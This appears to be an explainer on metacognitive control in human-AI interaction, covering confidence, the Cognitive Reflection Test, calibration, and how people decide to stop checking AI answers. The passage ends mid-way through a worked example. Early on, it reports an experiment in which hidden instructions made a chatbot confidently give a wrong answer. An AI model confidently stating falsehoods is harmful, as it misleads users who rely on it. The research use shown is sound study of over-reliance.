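# Metacognitive control in human-AI interaction: how confidence changes the time and thought people give to checking AI answers

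## What is metacognitive control, and why does it matter for checking AI answers?

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and psychologists divide it into two activities. Metacognitive monitoring means judging how well one's thinking is going, for example how likely an answer is to be right. Metacognitive control means acting on that judgment by stopping, continuing to think, checking, asking for help or declining to answer. Most early research studied memorising, and work on reasoning and problem solving came later. Now that chatbots are in common use, people also exercise metacognitive control whenever they decide how much effort to spend on an AI's answer before using it.

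A person might ask a chatbot, "If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets?" The chatbot answers "100 minutes" and gives an explanation in which machines, widgets and minutes all increase together. The right answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time and all 100 run at once. The person can accept the chatbot's answer, work the puzzle out, or look further, say by asking a colleague. Current chatbots rarely get such a short puzzle wrong, so researchers who study checking have to introduce the mistake deliberately. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with seven reworded puzzles of the same type. Hidden instructions made their chatbot give either the right answer or a confident version of the tempting wrong one, and participants were free to consult it, follow it or ignore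 it.

### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split thinking into two levels. Reading, recalling and calculating happen at the object level, and the meta-level holds a model of the object level. Monitoring carries information up to update that model, while control sends information down to start, continue or end a piece of work. They compared this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. Control by itself brings no information back, so someone who controls without monitoring cannot tell how the work is going.

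In the widgets case, following the chatbot's arithmetic is object-level work, feeling that the explanation makes sense is monitoring, and copying "100 minutes" into a report and moving on is control.

Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds the way an optics researcher treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions are worth measuring. They also held that people act on their monitoring even when it is inaccurate, because they have nothing else to go on. In one of their examples, a 1988 experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, people studied each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would get it right on a later test. They then recalled 49% of the items. The natural interpretation is that control worked as it should, because people stopped when they felt sure, but their confidence was mistaken. However, the experiment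 allowed only one study period per item, and Nelson and Narens left open how much motivation mattered, so some people may have stopped because they no longer wanted to study.

### From the puzzle to the final answer

Ackerman and Thompson (2017) extended the two-level scheme from memory to reasoning in *Meta-Reasoning*. They compare monitoring to a thermostat, which reads the temperature in the background and switches the furnace on or off. Their framework pairs each stage of solving a problem with a judgment and a decision.

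Before trying to solve a problem, a person forms an impression of whether it has a solution and whether they can find it. Ackerman and Thompson call this the initial judgment of solvability, and they expect it to determine whether the person tries, gives up or seeks help. Someone who hates arithmetic may give the widgets puzzle to a chatbot at this point, without first trying to work it out.

If the person does engage, they often think of an answer quickly. The confidence that comes with this first answer is called the feeling of rightness. The person then either gives the answer or reconsiders it.

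A person who reconsiders then spends longer trying out possible solutions, while keeping a running estimate of how good the current one is (intermediate confidence). At each point they can give the current answer, change strategy or carry on. Researchers have proposed several rules for when people stop deliberating (stopping rules). Ackerman and Thompson give the example of an engineer designing a bridge. Her first design feels only moderately right, so she looks for a better one. The second is better, but something bothers her, and after more thought she sees that it will exceed the client's budget. She now has a strong feeling of error and phones a colleague about cheaper materials.

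The process ends when the person either reaches a final answer, with a final level of confidence in it, or gives up. A person who gives up still has to judge whether the problem is solvable and so worth taking to somebody else.

The evidence for these stages is uneven. Researchers have studied the feeling of rightness most closely, while Ackerman and Thompson describe work on solvability judgments as still in its infancy. In experiments, people had stronger feelings of error after wrong answers than after right ones, but they had no chance to correct themselves, so the experiments couldn't show whether the feeling would have made them think again.

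The framework is useful for AI because it describes where confidence comes from. People can't directly tell whether they are right, so they infer it from cues such as how easily an answer came or how familiar the material looks. These cues are only loosely related to accuracy. Ackerman and Thompson report an experiment in which Topolinski and Reber showed people a problem followed by a proposed solution. People judged the solution correct more often when it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when it appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether or not it was correct. People also judge pronounceable scrambled words such as HIWEN to be easier to solve than unpronounceable ones such as HNWEI, although the pronounceable ones are harder.

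An AI's answer is rich in these cues because it arrives fast and reads smoothly. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, argue that people treat a chatbot's fluency, coherence and responsiveness as informative, so their confidence and readiness to act can grow without any increase in reliability. The paper presents a theoretical framework and reports no experiment. The 2017 framework doesn't directly cover AI answers, because in it the thinker produces the first answer and the feeling of rightness belongs to that answer. When a chatbot supplies "100 minutes", the first answer comes from outside, and experiments are needed to determine whether the same kind of feeling attaches to it, with the same consequences.

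### Confidence in what?

A person in the widgets case could be confident about at least three things: their own ability with this kind of puzzle, the AI, and the final answer they are about to use. Someone weak at arithmetic may have little confidence in themselves, a lot in the AI, and therefore a lot in "100 minutes". A production engineer might be just as sure of their final answer because they worked it out without relying on the chatbot. A researcher who recorded only confidence in the final answer could not tell these two people apart, and would probably mispredict which of them would catch a mistake.

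Self-confidence includes both confidence in doing a task and confidence in evaluating the result. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2024), Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues pointed out that as AI takes over producing content, users spend more of their effort evaluating it, so what matters is their confidence in their ability to evaluate. They count this as metacognitive because it is a judgment about one's own thinking. Confidence in the system is a judgment about something else, though the two probably interact. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed people's problem-solving over three waves, measured confidence that a solution was correct separately from confidence in being able to verify it. On several problems, confidence in verifying was clearly lower. People with this lower confidence have some reason to check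 further but doubt their ability to do so.

Shaw and Nave also measured the two separately, using a short questionnaire for trust in AI and a slider from 0 to 100 for participants' confidence in their own answers. Studies that ask a single question about "confidence" are harder to interpret, because an increase could mean that people have become more confident in themselves or only in the AI.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

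Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn that researchers often confuse the two, and illustrate the difference with an invented case.

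Irene and Tom each answer ten questions, and each gets six right. Irene says she is 60% sure of every answer. Tom, an example from Fleming and Lau, says he is 90% sure of each right answer and 80% sure of each wrong one. Irene is perfectly calibrated, but she has no sensitivity because her confidence is the same whether she is right or wrong. Tom's confidence perfectly separates his right answers from his wrong ones, although he is overconfident, averaging 86% confidence with only 60% correct.

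A standard measure puts numbers on this. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The average over all answers is the Brier score, and lower is better. It breaks into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

O depends only on how often the person is right, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both people. C is the calibration error, the average squared gap between each confidence level and the share of answers at that level that were right. R is resolution, which measures how much the share of right answers varies across confidence levels, and in this example it captures sensitivity.

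| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error (C) | Resolution (R) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Tom | 90% | 80% | 0.262 | 0.240 | 0.262 |

Irene and Tom have nearly the same overall score, but they need different help. Suppose each has time to check four of the ten answers. Irene's confidence doesn't help her choose which four, so on average she will find 1.6 of her four errors. Tom can find all four of his by checking the answers he feels least sure about. But he will do this only if his threshold for accepting an answer unchecked is between 80% and 90%. If he checks only answers below 75%, he will check nothing and miss all four errors. A person therefore needs sensitivity to tell which answers to check, and their calibration affects whether they check any.

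Sensitivity tends to look better on easier tasks, as Fleming and Lau explain, so a difference in sensitivity between two groups may come from how difficult their questions were. A single confidence rating for a whole test also cannot separate the two qualities. Shaw and Nave asked for one overall rating in their first two experiments and a rating on each item in the third, so only the third can show whether people's confidence dipped on the answers the AI got wrong.

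### Intuitive and deliberate thinking

The widgets puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the test to measure people's ability or disposition to resist the first answer that comes to mind. Frederick drew on the common distinction between fast, effortless thinking (System 1) and slower thinking that takes effort and concentration (System 2). Each of the three items has a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately (100 minutes for the widgets), and these answers dominate people's errors. Of 3,428 people, mostly university students, 33% got none of the three right and 17% got them all. Frederick also asked people how many others would solve a companion item about the price of a bat and a ball. Those who had given the intuitive wrong answer guessed 92%, while those who had solved it guessed 62%. These are estimates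 about other people, but they suggest that those who got the item wrong found it easy. The test also requires some arithmetic, so a low score need not mean a failure to reflect.

Most people can follow the correct solution once someone explains it, yet many stop at a wrong answer. Ackerman and Thompson offer three explanations. The wrong answer may feel strongly right, so the person sees no reason to reconsider it. It may feel only weakly right but still meet the person's low standard. Or the person may not care enough about getting it right to spend the time and effort. The third explanation does not depend on confidence, because a person can doubt "100 minutes" and still give it as their answer.

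### The claim in three links

Applied to AI, these ideas yield an account of why people let its mistakes through. It has three links:

1. The AI's answer raises the person's confidence.
2. Higher confidence cuts deliberation, so the person spends less time and thought before settling.
3. Less deliberation lets errors through that the person could have caught.

In the widgets case, the chatbot's fluent answer of "100 minutes" makes the person feel sure, so they skip the arithmetic and put the wrong figure in the report. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means people accepting wrong AI output they could have rejected. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and they add that this can be sensible when the system is better than the person. A short check is a mistake only when a longer one would have been worth the extra time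 and effort.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues that gives some direct evidence for the first link. People's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. But the experiment measured people's confidence in themselves, and the chain could equally depend on their confidence in the AI or in the final answer.

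Psychologists have studied the second link the longest, but much of the evidence for it consists of correlations between confidence and thinking time. Those correlations could arise because easy questions produce both high confidence and quick answers.

The third link holds only if thinking longer helps. Ackerman and Thompson note that people who reconsider a first answer often keep it, and that correct final answers were often correct from the start. Deliberation is also unusually useful on the widgets puzzle, because the question contains everything needed to expose the error. If a chatbot invents a court case, no amount of thought about the answer will reveal it, so the person has to check another source.

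Shaw and Nave's first experiment fits the idea that confidence leads people to think less before accepting an answer. Average confidence was 77% among people with the chatbot and 65% among people working alone. Accuracy was 46% for people working alone, but only 32% for people with the chatbot on puzzles where its answer was wrong. However, people rated their confidence after finishing all the puzzles. They may have taken the chatbot's answers to save effort and felt sure of them only afterwards, in which case confidence didn't cause them to take the answers. To tell these two explanations apart, a study has to measure confidence before people decide whether to keep thinking, and then measure how long they continue.

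## Do people think less when their first answer feels right?

On average, people think less when their first answer feels right, though how much less varies a good deal. Psychologists test this with the two-response procedure, in which a person answers a problem quickly, rates how right the answer feels, and then has unlimited time to answer the same problem again. When Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook used the procedure in 2011, people who felt less sure of a first answer spent longer on the second and changed it more often. Wang and Thompson (2019), in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*, list four kinds of reasoning problem on which researchers had found this pattern. However, the feeling of rightness often has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

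### One trial, step by step

Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, used syllogisms, which are short arguments whose conclusion may or may not follow from two premises. In one of them, every weed is an oak tree and every oak tree is a flower, and the conclusion is that every flower is a weed. Participants had to treat the premises as true, however silly, and say whether the conclusion followed. Here it doesn't, because there could be flowers that are not weeds. A trial went like this:

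1. The syllogism appears, and the person moves the mouse to "yes" or "no" as fast as they can. The time before the mouse starts to move shows roughly how easily an answer came to mind.
2. The person rates, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it is that this answer was correct. The rating is the feeling of rightness.
3. The same syllogism appears again, and the person takes as long as they need to get it right. The time they take is the rethinking time.
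4. The researchers compare the two answers. If they differ, the person has changed their mind.

The procedure requires people to give their first answer before they deliberate, so the instructions strongly emphasize speed. In *Reasoning about climate change*, which used the same method with arguments about the climate, participants read "You don't need to think about it" and learned that they would see each argument again.

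Instructions alone may not stop people from reasoning before they give their first answer. Stewart and colleagues' participants took seven to nine seconds on average before they moved the mouse. They spent much of that time reading, but they also had time for some reasoning. In *Fast Logic?*, Bago and De Neys used stricter methods, such as a tight deadline and a second task to do at the same time.

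Rating an answer might also make people think about it more. Wang and Thompson checked this by leaving the rating out of two of their four experiments, and people behaved in much the same way.

Rethinking time measures only how long people spent, not what they did, and no change to the procedure removes this limitation. Someone who takes 20 seconds may be testing the conclusion against a counterexample, or may be rereading the premises and finding reasons to keep the answer they already have. Checking whether people changed their answer helps a little, but a person who checks carefully and confirms a right answer leaves the same record as one who stares at the screen and then repeats it.

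### How much less do people think?

The 2011 experiments used different versions of problems to vary how right an answer was likely to feel. One experiment used base-rate problems, which give people numbers about a group and a description of one member. Suppose a group contains 995 accountants and five street musicians, and a person drawn at random from it is 23, plays the guitar and hates suits. The numbers suggest an accountant, but the description suggests a musician. If the group instead has 995 musicians and five accountants, both suggest a musician. Wang and Thompson report that when the two pieces of information conflicted, people felt less sure of their first answers, took longer to rethink them and changed them more often.

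Stewart and colleagues' two experiments, each with 40 students and 48 syllogisms, show roughly how large these differences are. The effect size d in the table is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

| | Answer kept | Answer changed | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of rightness (1–7), experiment 1 | 5.35 | 3.86 | 2.01 |
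| Feeling of rightness (1–7), experiment 2 | 4.64 | 3.36 | 1.55 |
| Rethinking time, experiment 1 | 11.4 s | 20.1 s | 1.30 |
| Rethinking time, experiment 2 | 12.2 s | 18.8 s | 1.70 |

People also tended to spend less time rethinking an answer when their feeling of rightness was stronger. The correlation, calculated for each person and then averaged, was −0.44 in the first experiment and −0.42 in the second. Because it compares each person's answers to different problems, it can't arise from some people being both more confident and quicker than others. Differences in how easy the problems were could still produce it.

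Squaring the correlation shows that the feeling of rightness accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation in how long a person rethinks. That is a lot for a single rating on a seven-point scale, but it leaves plenty of room for other influences. In the second experiment, people's feeling of rightness was the same in the second half of the session as in the first (4.53 and 4.52), yet their rethinking time fell from 14.2 to 12.1 seconds. Greater confidence can't explain that drop, so it must have another cause, perhaps practice or boredom.

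The extra thought raised accuracy only slightly, from 59.7% for first answers to 61.9% for final answers in the first experiment, and from 60.7% to 63.4% in the second. Guessing would give 50%. People changed their answers on about 17% of the problems. Each problem had only two possible answers, so every change either corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The averages imply that in every 100 problems, people corrected about ten mistakes and made about seven new ones.

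The paper's printed examples swap the labels "valid" and "invalid" for one type of syllogism. If the scoring contained the same error, these accuracy figures would be wrong, but the ratings, times and number of changes would be unaffected.

### Answers that come to mind quickly

Of the cues that make a first answer feel right, researchers have studied answer fluency the most. Answer fluency is how easily an answer comes to mind, and researchers usually measure it by speed. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, tested it on base-rate problems and on inferences from "if–then" statements. The faster people produced a first answer, the more right it felt. The more right it felt, the less time they spent rethinking it and the less often they changed it.

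Wang and Thompson found the same thing with syllogisms, although the differences were small. They split each person's answers at that person's median time. The faster half got an average rating of 83.5 out of 100 and the slower half 81.1 in the first experiment, and 85.6 and 82.3 in the second. People also said whether they would like another try at each problem. In the second experiment, they wanted one for 24% of their slow answers and 16% of their fast ones. In the other three experiments, the gap was three to seven percentage points in the same direction.

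Wang and Thompson also tried to change fluency by making some of the syllogisms easier. An easy syllogism requires picturing only one arrangement of the people involved (dentists, painters and cyclists, say), while a hard one requires at least two. People answered the easy ones faster and, in the two experiments that asked for a rating, felt surer of their answers. The theory predicts that they would also be keener to retry the hard ones, but only the first of the four experiments showed a clear difference. Wang and Thompson suggest that the manipulation was weak. About 56% of the answers to easy syllogisms were among the faster half of a person's answers, against 45% for hard ones, which supports this. The explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it still needs a test with a stronger manipulation.

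A clearer case comes from the selection task, a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, D, 3 and 7. People choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". They should turn the A and the 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Many people turn the A and the 3, the two cards named in the rule. Turning the 3 is useless, since any letter on its back would fit the rule.

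In a 2013 experiment that Wang and Thompson describe, Thompson, Evans and Campbell gave 104 people a version of this task in which they saw one card at a time and answered twice for each. People chose the cards named in the rule more quickly than they made other decisions, felt surer about those choices, rethought them for less time and changed them less often. In the example above, that ease would incline people towards the A, which is right, and the 3, which is wrong.

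Speed is an awkward measure of fluency because it reflects both thinking of an answer and physically giving it. People might judge their answers by the total time, in which case a slow response would feel less right even if the answer had come to mind at once. Stewart and colleagues tested this in two experiments by slowing the mouse during the first response on half of the trials, which added about three seconds. The average feeling of rightness hardly changed, at 5.12 with the normal mouse and 5.10 with the slow one in the first experiment, and 4.57 and 4.48 in the second. Rethinking time didn't differ reliably either. People changed their minds somewhat more often with the slow mouse in the first experiment (18.9% against 14.6%), but a few participants accounted for the difference and it did not recur in the second.

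So the feeling seems to come from producing the answer, and delays after that point don't weaken it. But people may have made allowance for the slow mouse because it was so obviously irrelevant. Memory research gives this some support, since people who wrote words with their weaker hand expected to remember fewer of them but remembered just as many. The experiments also can't show whether people sense the ease directly or infer it from how quickly the answer came.

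Fluency is also only one of several cues that affect how right an answer feels. In both of Stewart and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the time before the mouse moved and the feeling of rightness was only −0.17, which is about 3% of the variation. The true relation is probably stronger, because this crude measure includes reading time. But people also felt surer when the premises were believable, even though they were told to ignore believability. Ackerman and Thompson add that unfamiliar words in a problem weaken the feeling.

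### Text that is hard to read

If ease makes people stop thinking, making a problem harder to read might make them think more. Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre proposed this in 2007 and reported that people reasoned better when a problem appeared in hard-to-read type. The idea attracted attention because it offered an easy way to improve reasoning.

The 2007 finding that hard-to-read text improves reasoning has not held up. In five experiments with similar problems, Thompson and colleagues found that hard-to-read text had no effect on the feeling of rightness, confidence in the final answer or accuracy. People spent longer on it, but they didn't change their answers as a result. In two further experiments, hard-to-read text improved scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but only among people of high cognitive ability. Thompson and colleagues pointed out that the 2007 samples came from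 prestigious universities, which might explain the original result.

Even that narrower benefit now looks doubtful. Researchers pooled the original Cognitive Reflection Test experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read type had no effect on the share of problems solved. They also tested for a benefit among the most able people and found none. The type did slow people down slightly, so it seems to add reading time without adding much reasoning.

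These results separate answer fluency from reading fluency, which matters for AI because a chatbot's user doesn't produce the first answer and experiences only the ease of taking it in. The font experiments' evidence that reading ease has little effect on confidence may not apply here, because they varied how hard it was to make out the letters of a question. A chatbot's explanation is easy to take in because each step seems to follow from the one before. The closest result in this literature is still Topolinski and Reber's experiment on how soon a proposed solution appears, where the solution also came from someone else.

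### When two answers compete

A first answer also feels less right when another answer competes with it. Psychologists study this as conflict detection. They compare a problem in which intuition and logic lead to different answers with a version in which they lead to the same one, and see whether people are slower or less confident when the answers differ. The accountant and the street musician are one such pair.

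*The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times* describes two experiments using base-rate problems with four levels of agreement between the numbers and the description. People were slower and less confident when the two conflicted, whether or not they got the problem right. Someone who answers "musician" therefore tends to have some sense that the numbers favor a different answer.

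In a 2014 experiment cited by Ackerman and Thompson, Thompson and Johnson tested whether more able people think for longer or think better when they sense a conflict. The 103 participants took an intelligence test and used the two-response procedure to solve conflict and no-conflict versions of four kinds of problem. Conflict lowered the feeling of rightness for the more and the less able alike, but the more able responded to it more strongly. Their rethinking times and changes of mind differed more between the two versions. The more able were already more accurate in their first answers, and rethinking gave them no further advantage except on the base-rate problems.

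That result is hard to reconcile with the traditional account, in which able people reason better because they can hold back their first answer, picture the problem differently and then carry out the logic or arithmetic. These steps come after the first answer, so the advantage should appear in the second. Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018), in *Do smart people have better intuitions?*, also found that part of the advantage lies in first intuitions. In further support, Bago and De Neys found that people often gave the logically correct answer first, even under a stricter procedure with a deadline and a second task to occupy them. For some people on some problems, then, a first answer that feels strongly right is correct, and stopping early does not make them less accurate.

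### Why wrong answers that come easily escape review

A wrong answer can produce a strong feeling of rightness because the shortcuts that produce quick answers are just as quick when they fail. Ackerman and Thompson give an example from the 2011 experiments. Told that some artists are beekeepers and that all chemists are artists, many people conclude that some beekeepers are chemists. This doesn't follow, because the artists who keep bees and the artists who are chemists may be different people. But people can reach this conclusion by a simple shortcut, which is to take the less informative of the words "some" and "all" in the premises and use it in the conclusion. When conclusions fitted this shortcut, people judged them more quickly, felt surer of their judgments, and rethought and changed those judgments less. This happened whether or not the conclusion was valid.

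Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, measured how strong such misplaced confidence can be. Students at the University of Heidelberg (59 in one study, 90 in another) took the three-item test that includes the widgets puzzle and answered general-knowledge questions that proved about equally difficult. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 9, and were as confident in their wrong answers to the puzzles as in their right answers to the general-knowledge questions. They also overestimated how many puzzles they had solved (in the first study, they estimated 2.4 out of 3 on average but had solved 1.9), while they slightly underestimated their general-knowledge scores.

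The students were more confident in their right answers to the puzzles than in their wrong ones, with an effect size of about 0.46 in both studies. For general knowledge questions, the effect sizes were 1.24 and 0.83. Confidence on the puzzles was very high when students were right and still above the middle of the scale when they were wrong. People can therefore register a conflict without acting on it, because if they review only the answers that feel doubtful, a small drop from high confidence won't prompt a review.

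A third study, with 100 people recruited online, shows that people get the puzzles wrong mainly because of the tempting answer, not because they can't do the arithmetic. Mata wrote new problems that resembled the puzzles but had no tempting answer. In one, a cake and a piece of fruit cost $8.47 together and the cake costs $6.71, so finding the price of the fruit takes a subtraction. The arithmetic is harder than in the original puzzles, but people solved an average of 2.4 of these three problems, compared with 1.4 of the three with a tempting answer.

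People who solve the puzzles are often better at judging their answers too. Mata suggests that they are especially confident because they thought of the tempting answer and saw why it was wrong, so they can compare two answers, while people who stop at the tempting answer have only one.

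## How do people decide that they have thought enough, and when should they stop?

People seem to stop thinking when they feel confident enough in their answer, and on many tasks the confidence they require falls the longer they work. They also limit how long they will spend, and if they are allowed not to answer, they give up on problems that feel hopeless. Psychologists reached this description in stages, because each simpler rule failed to explain something people do. Whether people stop at the right point depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether more thought would find it.

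### A fixed target

The oldest stopping rule, the discrepancy reduction model, comes from research on memorising, including Nelson and Narens's work. A person chooses a target, such as being 80% sure, and keeps working until their confidence reaches it. The target depends on the circumstances, so a student who only needs to pass will set it lower than one who wants top marks.

This rule explains why people spend the most time on the hardest items, since they start furthest from the target. But it also implies that slow answers end with the same confidence as quick ones, because everybody stops at the target. In most tasks, though, slow answers end with lower confidence. The rule also implies that someone who can't reach 80% confidence on a problem will never stop thinking about it.

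People tend to be less confident in answers that took them longer. The usual explanation is answer fluency, meaning that an answer feels doubtful because it came slowly. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, objects that if people based their confidence on their own effort, time and confidence should be very strongly correlated, but the correlations are typically moderate (−0.42 in one study from 2006). This objection isn't decisive, because other cues, such as how believable a premise is, also affect confidence and would weaken the correlation even if fluency were the main cause.

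### A target that falls

Ackerman set out a different explanation in full in *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014). In this model, people at first accept only an answer they are very sure of. They accept less confidence as time passes, and when they reach their time limit, they submit the best answer they have or give up. Their confidence in the answer they are considering can rise throughout, while the level they require falls until the two meet.

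Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, reported an early test with 44 students. Each puzzle showed three words, such as pine, crab and sauce, and the students looked for a fourth that goes with each (apple). They rated their confidence after three seconds and then every 15 seconds until they answered. Half of them could press a "don't know" button instead of answering.

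Ackerman sorted each student's answers into quarters, from fastest to slowest. Confidence rose between the first rating and the last, but students were less sure of their final answers the longer they took. In one of the two groups, the first rating on the second-fastest quarter of puzzles averaged 33%, and the students kept thinking. On the slowest quarter, their final confidence also averaged 33%, but they submitted their answers. Students therefore settled late for a level of confidence that had not satisfied them early, although these averages come from different puzzles and don't show anyone rejecting an answer and later accepting the same one.

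Students' slow answers still ended with low confidence when they could press a "don't know" button instead of answering, and 19 of the 22 students who had the button used it. This suggests that students weren't handing in weak answers only because they had to write something. In a second experiment, 40 other students solved 12 problems with tempting wrong answers, including the widgets puzzle. They were more confident overall, but again less so when they had taken longer.

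A fixed confidence target with a time limit could also produce some slow, low-confidence answers, but only when people reached the limit. In Ackerman's 2026 experiments with verbal analogies, confidence fell in almost a straight line from each person's fastest answers to their slowest, which fits a declining target better.

The decline also depends on circumstances. In *Availability of Help in Solving Compound Remote Associates Problems*, Deeva and Vladimirov (2026) summarise three of the 2014 experiments, in which people accepted lower confidence on harder puzzles and on puzzles that the instructions marked as less important, and a time limit made the required level drop faster. The shape of the decline is still unsettled. In the 2014 model the required level falls in a straight line, while Deeva and Vladimirov fitted their own data to the logarithm of time, which implies a steep drop at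 first and a slower one later. In *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov applied the model to real web searches as well as to puzzles, and noted that it predicts a curved relation between confidence and time.

The drift-diffusion model is a closely related theory of quick choices, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In this model, noisy evidence builds up for one option or the other, and the person chooses when the total reaches a boundary. A constant boundary works like a fixed target, though in some versions the boundary moves inwards over time, like a falling target.

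A falling boundary can be sensible when someone is comparing two options without knowing how different they are. If the evidence is still evenly balanced after a long look, the options are probably about equally good, and looking longer would help little. But researchers have tested these models mainly on brief choices between two given options, whereas solving a puzzle also requires thinking of the options.

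### Deciding whether to give an answer at all

Neither of these rules explains why people often give up on a problem quickly. Under the diminishing criterion model, someone without a good enough answer gives up only when they reach the time limit.

An older line of research on memory had already examined the choice between answering and leaving a blank. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, proposed that people estimate the chance that their best answer is right and give the answer only if that chance reaches a criterion. The criterion depends on the payoffs. If a right answer earns G, a wrong one costs K and a blank costs nothing, answering pays when

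chance of being right > K ÷ (G + K)

Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first answered every question, guessing where necessary, and rated how likely each answer was to be right. They then took the same test again, but were allowed to leave answers blank. One group gained one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, so they should have answered whenever they were more than 50% sure. The other group lost ten shekels for a wrong answer, so they should have answered only when they were more than about 91% sure (10 ÷ 11).

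The confidence criteria that best fitted the students' choices averaged 61% with the small penalty and 84% with the large one. The students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, so they were too cautious when the penalty was small and not cautious enough when it was large. A simple threshold on confidence correctly described 92% of their decisions, and using one served them fairly well. When students had to write in their own answers and answer every question, 47% of their answers were right. When they could choose which answers to give, 76% were right with the small penalty and 88% with the large one, although they gave fewer right answers in total.

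A second experiment tested what happens when confidence is a poor guide. Thirty students answered ordinary questions mixed with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. Koriat and Goldsmith measured correlations with gamma, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between confidence and being right was 0.90 for ordinary questions but only 0.26 for deceptive ones. The correlation between confidence and choosing to answer was 0.95 for ordinary questions and 0.88 for deceptive ones. The students still relied on their confidence when it was a poor predictor of being right, and they needed about the same level of confidence to answer either kind of question. Like Nelson and Narens, Koriat and Goldsmith conclude that people have no better basis for deciding whether to answer.

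Ackerman reports that in her 2014 experiments on reasoning puzzles, people answered "don't know" on about 25% of the three-word puzzles and got 55% of the rest right. They answered "don't know" on only 7% of the puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, even though they were right only about 35% of the time on those.

### A threshold for opting out

Ackerman's 2026 model keeps the falling target and the time limit, and adds a low confidence threshold for opting out. If confidence starts or drops below this threshold, the person concludes that more thought is hopeless and quits, however little time has passed.

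She tested the model in three experiments with 596 people. Two used verbal analogies with four possible answers (chick is to hen as calf is to what?), and the third reanalysed an earlier experiment on general knowledge. People chose an answer and rated their confidence in it. In most groups, they could then opt out instead of submitting it. Typically, a right answer gained two points or pence, a wrong one lost two, and opting out changed nothing.

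On the analogies, people were less confident in the answers they took longer to submit, with correlations between time and confidence averaging from −0.29 to −0.46 across groups. Average confidence in withdrawn answers was between 30% and 47%, depending on the group, and within each group it was about the same whether people had opted out early or late. Ackerman concludes that people lower the confidence they require to submit an answer as time passes, but keep the same threshold for opting out.

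She had considered two reasons why the threshold might change over time, but she found neither a fall nor a rise. It might fall because people become less willing to quit after working on a problem for a long time. Or it might rise because people give up when they are making too little progress, a rule that some memory researchers use to explain when people stop studying. Under that rule, a level of confidence that is promising after five seconds would be disappointing after 30.

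The evidence for a level threshold is weaker than the evidence that people have some threshold. Many people opted out too few times to show an individual trend, and Ackerman's statistical test for the absence of a trend treated average correlations of up to 0.30 as equivalent to zero. People also had to choose an answer before they could opt out, so the recorded times show when they settled on an answer they would withdraw, which may be later than when they lost hope. In a pilot study, people who could opt out without answering first did so about as often, but that doesn't show whether they opted out sooner.

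On the general-knowledge questions, people's confidence in the answers they submitted did not fall with time, so the older idea of a fixed confidence target fit those results better. Nobody has yet explained convincingly why the target falls in some tasks and stays level in others.

| Rule | When the person stops | What it explains | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Confidence reaches a set level | Harder items take longer | Slow answers with low confidence; giving up |
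| Falling target and time limit | Confidence reaches a level that drops with time, or time runs out | Slow answers end with lower confidence; nobody thinks forever | Giving up early |
| Falling target, time limit and opt-out threshold | As above, or confidence is below a low, level threshold | People give up early as well as late | Why the target falls only in some tasks |

Having help available, as chatbot users do, may also change the level of confidence people aim for before they stop. Deeva and Vladimirov had 40 students solve ten three-word puzzles without help and then 20 more on which they could ask for an extra clue. On puzzles that students answered without using the clue, confidence fell less steeply with time spent than it had before help was available. Deeva and Vladimirov suggest that offering help lets people keep their standards high for longer.

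Two other explanations are possible. Help always came in the second part, so practice could explain the difference. Students also asked for the clue on 36% of the puzzles, and in about half of those cases their confidence averaged well under 10%. Using the clue on those puzzles would raise students' average confidence in their remaining answers, even if nobody's standards had changed.

### A worked example

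Some invented numbers show what these rules imply when an AI supplies the answer. Suppose a person's required confidence starts at 90% and falls by half a percentage point per second, so that after t seconds it is 90 − 0.5t. They face a hard problem alone. Their confidence starts at 40% and rises by half a point per second as they work. They stop when the two lines meet:

90 − 0.5t = 40 + 0.5t

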